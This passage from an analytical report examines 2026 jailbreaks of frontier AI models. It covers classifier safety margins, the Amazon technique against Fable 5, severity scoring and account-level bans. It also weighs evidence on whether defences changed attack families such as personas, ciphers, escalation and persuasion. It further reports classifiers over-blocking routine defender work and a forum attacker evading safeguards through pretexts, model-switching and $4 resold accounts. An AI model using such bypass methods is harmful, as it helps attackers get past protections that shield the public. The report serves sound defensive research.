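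The public evidence favours Anthropic's account, since the company named the models it had compared and the government published no similar evidence. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and chose the outside expert who read the report. The comparisons also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. They show that those flaws were easy to find, but not whether the same technique could get Fable 5 to find harder ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise.

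Critics also disagreed about who was to blame for the shutdown. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every provider's safeguards have such weaknesses. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some export limits may be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

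### Blocking the technique

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

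Anthropic had its new classifier ready less than three weeks after the government order. OpenAI took between three and about eight months to make most of the shared jailbreaks of early 2023 fail on GPT-3.5. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had to comply with an order and had only one technique to block.

The 99% figure also applies only to the Amazon technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants of it. In the 2024 experiment, the retrained classifier did clearly better on attacks it had seen than on variants. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Yet Anthropic's own list of harmless activities includes debugging, patching and secure coding, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

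In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do these tasks every day. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to defend themselves with a weaker model whenever the classifier makes a mistake. Attackers can use open models or other companies' models.

Independent tests from July 2026 partly support her last point. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than Fable 5, and each was jailbroken for less than $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

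Anthropic's evidence that the bypass was harmless also weakens the case for blocking it. If Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, sending the request there doesn't stop an attacker from finding them. The new classifier adds protection only when Fable 5 could find a flaw that Opus 4.8 would miss, and defenders need Fable 5 most for those same flaws. As with other innocent reframing, the request alone doesn't show whether an attacker or a defender sent it.

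### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. Ambiguous requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities, and clearly harmful ones, such as building a chain of exploits, fall beyond this margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier release. Anthropic accepted the extra false positives so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

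To see how the margin works, suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 10. The table compares a threshold of 45, which has no margin, with one of 25.

| Request | Normal score | Score with the jailbreak | Threshold of 45 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws in some code | 30 | 20 | Allowed anyway | Jailbreak succeeds |
| Search a system for flaws | 50 | 40 | Jailbreak succeeds | Jailbreak fails |
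| Combine flaws into an attack | 90 | 80 | Jailbreak fails | Jailbreak fails |

With the lower threshold, the jailbreak no longer helps anyone search for flaws. But it now gets a harmless request past the classifier, which would otherwise have blocked it, and people may report this as a jailbreak. Lowering the threshold can therefore increase the number of reported jailbreaks while making the model safer. In Anthropic's view, all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by 30 June were minor ones of this kind.

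The margin helps less against a jailbreak that lowers scores a lot. A jailbreak that took 70 points off every request would get even the combined attack past the lower threshold. Universal jailbreaks can do roughly this, so Anthropic has to find and fix them separately.

### Scoring severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the industry had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Its four criteria are capability gain beyond existing tools, breadth across attack tasks, ease of weaponisation (how little effort a real attack would take) and discoverability.

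Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while the other criteria describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low for capability gain. It would probably score moderately for ease of weaponisation, because the request was simple but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards. Its discoverability was low while only Amazon knew of it and rose sharply once newspapers described it.

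For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. If providers give less serious jailbreaks lower priority, narrow techniques that add little to existing tools may survive for a long time.

The scores will depend on who makes the comparisons. Scoring capability gain, the main point of dispute in June, requires someone to test what other models can do, and a company has an interest in finding that they can do the same. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, which also covers capability gain, scope and ease of use. Ferreira (2026) likens it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A common scale would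 at least make it easier to see where two assessments differ.

### Narrowing the biology filter

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's first biology classifier broad, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The classifier blocked almost every biology question.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In its tests, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

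Anthropic says it trained the classifier to separate harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately. Unlike raising the threshold for blocking, this need not let more attacks through, and it had worked well in Anthropic's first chemical-weapons system. But in the announcement, Anthropic says only that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Without attack success rates from before and after the update, outsiders can't tell whether the narrower margin made any jailbreaks easier.

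### A "resolved" jailbreak that still worked

A provider may also close a report without removing the weakness. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, published an advisory about two jailbreaks (The Hacker News, 2025). Both worked on several companies' chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, with almost the same wording. One, called Inception, places one fictional scenario inside another, so it belongs to the role-play family.

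In December 2026 a security researcher complained that the Inception jailbreak still worked on Claude, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to an article in IEEE Spectrum. Two of the researcher's seven jailbreaks had worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked both as "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, the researcher tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer later messages about it.

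This is one person's account, but CERT/CC's advisory confirms that the technique was public and that Claude had been vulnerable to it. If the rest is accurate, Anthropic had not blocked even the known wording, which is the easiest part of any fix. "Resolved" could still have been true at the time if a later model or a change to the safeguards brought the weakness back. Providers could catch such cases by rerunning old jailbreaks on every new version.

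By contrast, Anthropic gave the Amazon technique a dedicated classifier within weeks, despite considering it minor. Government pressure probably explains much of the difference. The subject may matter too, since the researcher's examples included recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, while Anthropic has concentrated its classifiers on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But the examples also included advice on uranium enrichment, which is much closer to those classifiers' focus.

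### Counting flags across an account

When a classifier checks each exchange separately, a persistent attacker gets a new chance with every attempt. Account-level monitoring counts the flags across all of a user's messages, so the provider can investigate, restrict or ban the account even if every attempt failed.

Suppose a classifier catches 99% of attempts with a particular jailbreak. An attacker who can keep trying will need 100 attempts on average to get through. If the provider bans the account after five flags, the attacker has only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of getting through before the ban, even though the classifier hasn't improved.

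False positives tend to fall on the same people, so some honest users are much more likely than others to reach the five-flag limit. If a security engineer's work triggers the classifier 5% of the time, 200 messages will produce about ten flags on average, and about 97% of such engineers would reach the limit. If false positives were independent and each message had only a 0.1% chance of a false flag, someone who sent 200 messages would reach the limit only about twice in a million cases.

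A wide safety margin therefore makes a flag weaker evidence of misuse. A provider that bans people automatically would have to give less weight to flags from the margin, or have someone review the conversations first. Reviewers need stored messages, which is one reason Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days. The company says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

Bans also change which jailbreaks are worth using, because they make the number of flags per success matter as much as the success rate. Without bans, an attacker with a cheap automated tool has little reason to care whether it fails ten times or ten thousand times before it works. Bans should therefore hurt automated search and other trial-and-error methods most. They should hurt innocent reframing and splitting less, because the individual messages often look harmless enough to avoid flags.

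*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack of February 2026, run from accounts exempt from bans, needed hundreds of thousands of queries against each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The providers would probably have banned ordinary accounts for that many flagged queries long before the search finished.

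An attacker can open more accounts, so a provider may also need to connect suspicious activity across those accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) found that judging similar queries as a group, without account data, stopped known automated attacks but not attacks adapted to that defence.

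## Did defences cause the change, or would attacks have changed anyway?

Attacks on the best-defended models in 2026 differ from those of 2023, and the differences appeared after a series of new defences. This doesn't prove that the defences caused them, because over the same years models also became much more capable, attackers gained a wider choice of models, and the websites where people shared jailbreaks became popular and then declined.

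Three kinds of evidence would support the claim that a defence caused a shift in jailbreak techniques: attackers changed techniques after the defence arrived and not before, the same attacks work less often with the defence than without it, and the shift is weaker in domains and models that lack the defence. Researchers have often shown that a defence makes a family of attacks fail, but they have rarely observed whether attackers then stopped using those attacks.

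### The same attacks with and without a defence

Experiments that add or remove one defence give the clearest evidence. For example, Anthropic's tests of its first classifiers compared the same prompts with and without each layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes close to this for safety training. OpenAI had attacking models write jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks, then ran the jailbreaks on several GPT models without their usual classifiers. The table shows the share of attacks each model refused for three of the five kinds of request. Astra is the most capable of the new models and Luna is the cheapest.

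| Request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The table exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had told the attacking models to get past earlier GPT models, so almost any new model would have done better than those. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, which guards against memorised attacks but doesn't make the comparison fair to the older models. Still, a rise from about 6% to 97% is very large, and Astra also did better against attackers that adapted to its answers over several messages.

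The evidence on timing is much thinner, because public collections of jailbreaks don't include counts of attacks by family before and after a known change in defences. A provider could fill this gap by applying a new classifier to a random half of its accounts for a few weeks. If attackers switched from personas to ciphers only on those accounts, the classifier would be the cause. But the provider would have to leave weaker defences on the other half, which would be hard to justify for requests about weapons.

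### Do older families last longer on less guarded subjects?

Providers have created a rough version of this experiment by protecting some subjects better than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI limits its misuse monitors to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical risks. If these defences drove out the older families, those families should last longer on other subjects.

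One way to check is to look at how long the UK AI Security Institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The table shows the institute's figures for the two comparisons already mentioned and for a third, between providers, which Davies also gave in his talk.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (earlier system) | More than 7 hours (later system) |
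| Two kinds of misuse, same model | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Two providers' recent models, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The comparison within one model is the most useful for judging cause, because the model's general abilities are the same in both cases. In the comparison over time, the publicly known attack that had beaten the earlier system was no longer enough, so the experts had to develop a new jailbreak. The stronger defence led these attackers to change technique, although they were professionals whose job was to get past it.

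Davies calls time a rough measure, and the figures come from only a few systems. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't say which families of techniques its experts used on each subject, so ten minutes could mean that an old persona still worked or that they quickly found a new trick. Biology also differs from other subjects in ways besides its defences. The institute says misuse may be easier to block without hurting ordinary users when the knowledge involved has few harmless applications, so some of the gap might remain even if providers put the same effort into every subject.

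An update to Grok provides a better test. Timm and colleagues tried the same 500 expert-designed combinations of known techniques on Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Ten of them were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older version, and none were on the newer one. For chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives and cyber requests, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or grew. A general improvement would probably have reduced the number in every domain, so the developer seems to have strengthened its biology defences in particular, though Timm and colleagues don't say what it changed.

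The zero may be an undercount, because the automated judges missed 33% of the biology jailbreaks that human reviewers had identified. A technique counted as universal only if it worked on more than 75% of a domain's questions. If the judges missed a random third of the successes, even a technique that worked on every question would score about 67% on average. But the same judges found ten universal jailbreaks on the older version, so the decline is probably real.

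Results for Claude fit the prediction less well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested attacks on Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the answer as harmful. Six fixed techniques, among them Base64, ciphers, splitting and a DAN-style persona, were tried 46,956 times on each model and succeeded 80 times on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Claude Fable 5.

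Most of those categories lie outside the fields that Anthropic is known to guard most heavily, yet the old techniques failed there too. Even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 had been in one category of average size, the success rate in that category would have been only 1.7%. Safety training is the most likely reason, because it covers many more subjects than the strongest classifiers do. A defence may still have stopped these techniques from working on Claude, but the classifiers can't be the whole explanation.

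Adaptive attacks showed larger differences between subjects. TAP, which keeps rewriting its prompt, succeeded on 8.5% of all requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.0% with Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable on exploit development and ransomware, where the Fable models' rates were close to zero. Fable's stricter cyber classifier should produce that difference. But the Fable models' rates were also close to zero on election interference, which is far from the subjects those classifiers cover, so other differences between the models must also matter.

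### Could more capable models explain the change?

The evidence is mostly against the idea that old tricks stopped working mainly because models became more capable, although a more capable model might see through them without any new defence. In the UK AI Security Institute's competition with Gray Swan, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. GPT-6 Luna scored about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's three tests of health questions, but it refused 74% of the high-risk biology attacks, compared with 6% for Sol. Different training explains that gap better than greater ability does, although OpenAI warns that Luna may also refuse more legitimate requests.

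Newer models also don't resist every family of attacks better. Franco tested a method that rewrites a request once, using persuasion such as an appeal to authority, with no feedback from the model's reply. It succeeded on 0.4% of requests with Fable 5 but on 7.6% with the later Fable 5.1. TAP's success rate rose much less, from 5.0% to 8.8%. If attackers first used the two methods equally often, the selection formula predicts that persuasion would make up 8% of attacks in the next round on Fable 5 and 47% on Fable 5.1.

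An update can thus make a family of jailbreaks effective again, even if the provider didn't mean to weaken that part of its defences. The size of this change is uncertain because the attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1 was newer and may have written more persuasive prompts.

Greater model capability helps explain why some new attacks exist. Stronger models can decode complex ciphers and still give good answers. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a more capable system can be easier to attack if it can decode text that the weaker model monitoring it can't. But attackers had little reason to use complex ciphers until classifiers began checking the text, since a cipher may only make the answer worse when there is no filter to evade.

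### Attackers who change models or buy access

An attacker whose technique stops working can also switch to another model, and the cost of a jailbreak differs widely between models. Timm and colleagues estimated that random combinations of known techniques would produce a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about 50 times the Gemini estimate.

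These estimates leave out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, so they are a weak guide to what an expert would need. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those particular attacks before it released the model. The high estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore applies to an attacker who recombines known techniques without adjusting them to the model's replies.

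An attacker who switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may be using one only a few months behind the leading closed models. The UK AI Security Institute found that, on cyber tasks, recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Users of an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, so they may not need a jailbreak.

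The selection formula leaves out such departures, which can change the mix of attacks considerably. Suppose 80 of 100 attackers on one model use personas and 20 use gradual escalation. A new defence stops the persona attacks, and 70 of their users leave for another model. Escalation's share rises from 20% to 67%, or 20 of the remaining 30 attackers. The defence caused that change, but most of the persona attacks moved to the other model instead of disappearing.

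One attacker, known as Trim, combined several of these options. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the case, drawing on research by Cato Networks, which sells security products. In a post on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026, Trim shared six methods for getting past Claude Opus's safeguards. One method combined gradual escalation with a professional pretext. For requests that Claude still refused, Trim recommended other models, including Kimi and GLM-5.

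By 21 June Trim was advertising a tool that scans websites for weaknesses. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious flaws and GLM-5 to write reports. Trim claimed that one of the six methods worked 90% of the time, but Trim was soon selling a product built on these methods, and the article cites no independent test.

Trim published the methods more than two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its broad cyber classifier, so that classifier can't have prompted them. Trim did respond to refusals, but partly by switching models. Trim still used Claude for the hardest part of the work, which suggests that the other models weren't full substitutes.

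Trim also reported paying a reseller on Telegram $4 for access to Claude. Prices like that would weaken account bans. In the earlier example of a ban after five flags, each account had about a 5% chance of success. An attacker would therefore need about 20 accounts on average to get through once, which would cost about $80 at $4 each. The provider could raise that cost by linking the accounts or shutting down the reseller.

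Other criminals seem to be comparing models too. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens describes forum and Telegram activity from July 2025 to July 2026. Users were trying obfuscation, automatic retries, testing on several models, and tools that route requests between models. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, and the article gives no counts, so it is evidence that these practices exist but not that they are common.

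### Fashion and the behaviour of ordinary users

Stevens also found jailbreak prompts from 2023 still in circulation, including one advertised for ChatGPT. Success alone is unlikely to explain this, since most prompts shared in that period had already failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. People may copy a jailbreak because it is famous, free or easy to find. A larger community will also produce more variants and new techniques, even if the defences stay the same.

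*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined what a much wider group of users typed. It collected about 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most came from general chat services, and others came from a site where people shared ChatGPT conversations and from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 and 2024. The detailed analysis used a sample of 103,981 conversations.

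The researchers defined jailbreaks by their results and ignored the user's intent. Software scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic, as a failed one if only the user's were, and as normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 failed jailbreaks, together about 5% of the conversations.

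The researchers then compared the three groups on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how far the text could be compressed, and how predictable it was to a language model. They expressed each difference as Cliff's delta:

δ = P(*X* > *Y*) − P(*X* < *Y*)

Here *X* is the value for a random message from one group and *Y* the value for a random message from another. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means *X* is always higher. Creo and colleagues called any delta below 0.15 in size negligible, and 33 of the 36 comparisons fell below that. The largest delta was 0.20, for length, so messages from one group were longer in about 60% of random pairs.

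Only one dataset, WildChat, covered a long enough period to show change over time. The toxicity of the models' answers fell in June 2023 (a delta of −0.217) and stayed lower apart from a small rise in the last month. The complexity of users' messages hardly changed (an average monthly delta of −0.025). Creo and colleagues attribute the safer answers to model updates. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a limited level of complexity, which contradicts the common view of an escalating arms race.

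This is some of the best public evidence on timing for ordinary users. If a model becomes safer and people keep writing prompts much as before, the defence has reduced harm without making most of them adapt. The evidence also suggests that techniques invented by experts don't automatically spread to the public.

But the measures could easily miss a switch from one family of techniques to another, because a persona story and a series of polite questions can be equally long, readable and predictable. Someone who replaces an elaborate persona with a plausible excuse may even write a simpler prompt that is harder to block. A large move to ciphers would probably have shown up, because encoded text is unusually hard to predict.

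The toxicity score also counts a crude sexual request as an attempted jailbreak even if the user tried no trick, while a politely worded request for weapons advice can count as normal. Innocent reframing and gradual escalation, which safety training handles least well, are therefore among the technique families most likely to be missing from the jailbreak groups.

A small group of skilled attackers also has little effect on an average. If jailbreak messages started out exactly as complex as normal ones, and one in ten then became more complex than any normal message, Cliff's delta would rise to only 0.1, which still counts as negligible. Davies expects attacks to grow more complex wherever dedicated adversaries keep trying, because his team has answered each improvement in defences with more sophisticated methods. His team is paid to do that, so its experience is weak evidence about casual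 users. Davies may still be right about the few users who could do the most damage, even if Creo and colleagues are right about most users.

The study's data is also too old to show how anyone responded to the strongest defences now in use. The newest conversations seem to be from DEF CON in August 2024, five months before Anthropic published its results on constitutional classifiers.

One of the study's findings supports fashion and circumstance as explanations. Some of the largest differences were between the two DEF CON events, with a delta of −0.45 for length, even though both drew on the same community. Most differences between specialised jailbreak communities and the general public were small or negligible. Each event's format probably had more effect than any defence on how people wrote.

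### Attacks that stay private

Public collections miss the attacks that people keep private. Stevens found jailbreaks circulating in direct messages and private channels as well as on open forums, and confidentiality agreements hide many of the attacks found through bounties. OpenAI reports that the cyber jailbreaks it already knew about did not produce working exploits on GPT-6 Astra. It also searched for new techniques and found jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, and it took measures against them. Selection should produce this pattern of old attacks failing while new ones succeed. But OpenAI doesn't describe the new jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell whether they belong to new families or are variants of old ones.

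The attacks missing from public collections are unlikely to be a random sample. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public techniques they tested because they expected providers to have patched the best-known wordings. An attacker with a working jailbreak therefore has a reason to hide it, and that reason grows stronger as better defences make a replacement harder to find. Public collections would then fill up with old prompts that no longer work, and could appear stable just when successful attacks were changing fastest. This weakens Creo and colleagues' case for stability, as well as the evidence about attackers from the slow decay of the 2023 jailbreak detector. It matters less for the UK AI Security Institute's timings, because its experts develop new attacks themselves when the public ones fail.
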